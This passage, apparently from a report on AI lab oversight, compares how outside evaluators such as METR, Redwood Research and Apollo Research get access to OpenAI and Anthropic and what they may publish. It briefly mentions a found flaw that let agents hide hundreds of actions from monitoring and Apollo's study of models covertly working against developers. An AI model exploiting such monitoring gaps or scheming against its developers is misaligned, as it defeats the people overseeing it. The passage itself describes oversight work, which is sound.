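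A pilot at OpenAI shows how useful outside review can be. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks in July and August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary.

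In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. The team will have access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

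The terms of publication differ a good deal:

| Review | What the evaluators could see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's February report | The report, an unpublished supplement and answers to questions | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal version of its August report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
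| METR on AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence; METR could disclose this |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer pilot | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary only; the evaluators could not disclose redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information; Apollo can explain the effect |
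| METR's embedded staff at Anthropic, from October | Access similar to an employee's | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo may need to find the logs before it can tell the public. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

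Gyges's criticism applies to all these arrangements, because the company decides whether to give the evaluators access. METR takes no payment, but it receives model access and computing credits from the companies. So far this hasn't stopped METR from publishing unwelcome findings, including that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But nobody knows how it would act if a finding were likely to end its access. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but examiners have legal powers that a bank can't withdraw.

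An assessor who quotes an embedded evaluator should therefore include what the evaluator disclosed about redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the text notes it. Readers can largely judge those conclusions from what METR published, but they have to rely much more on METR's judgement for the finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed.
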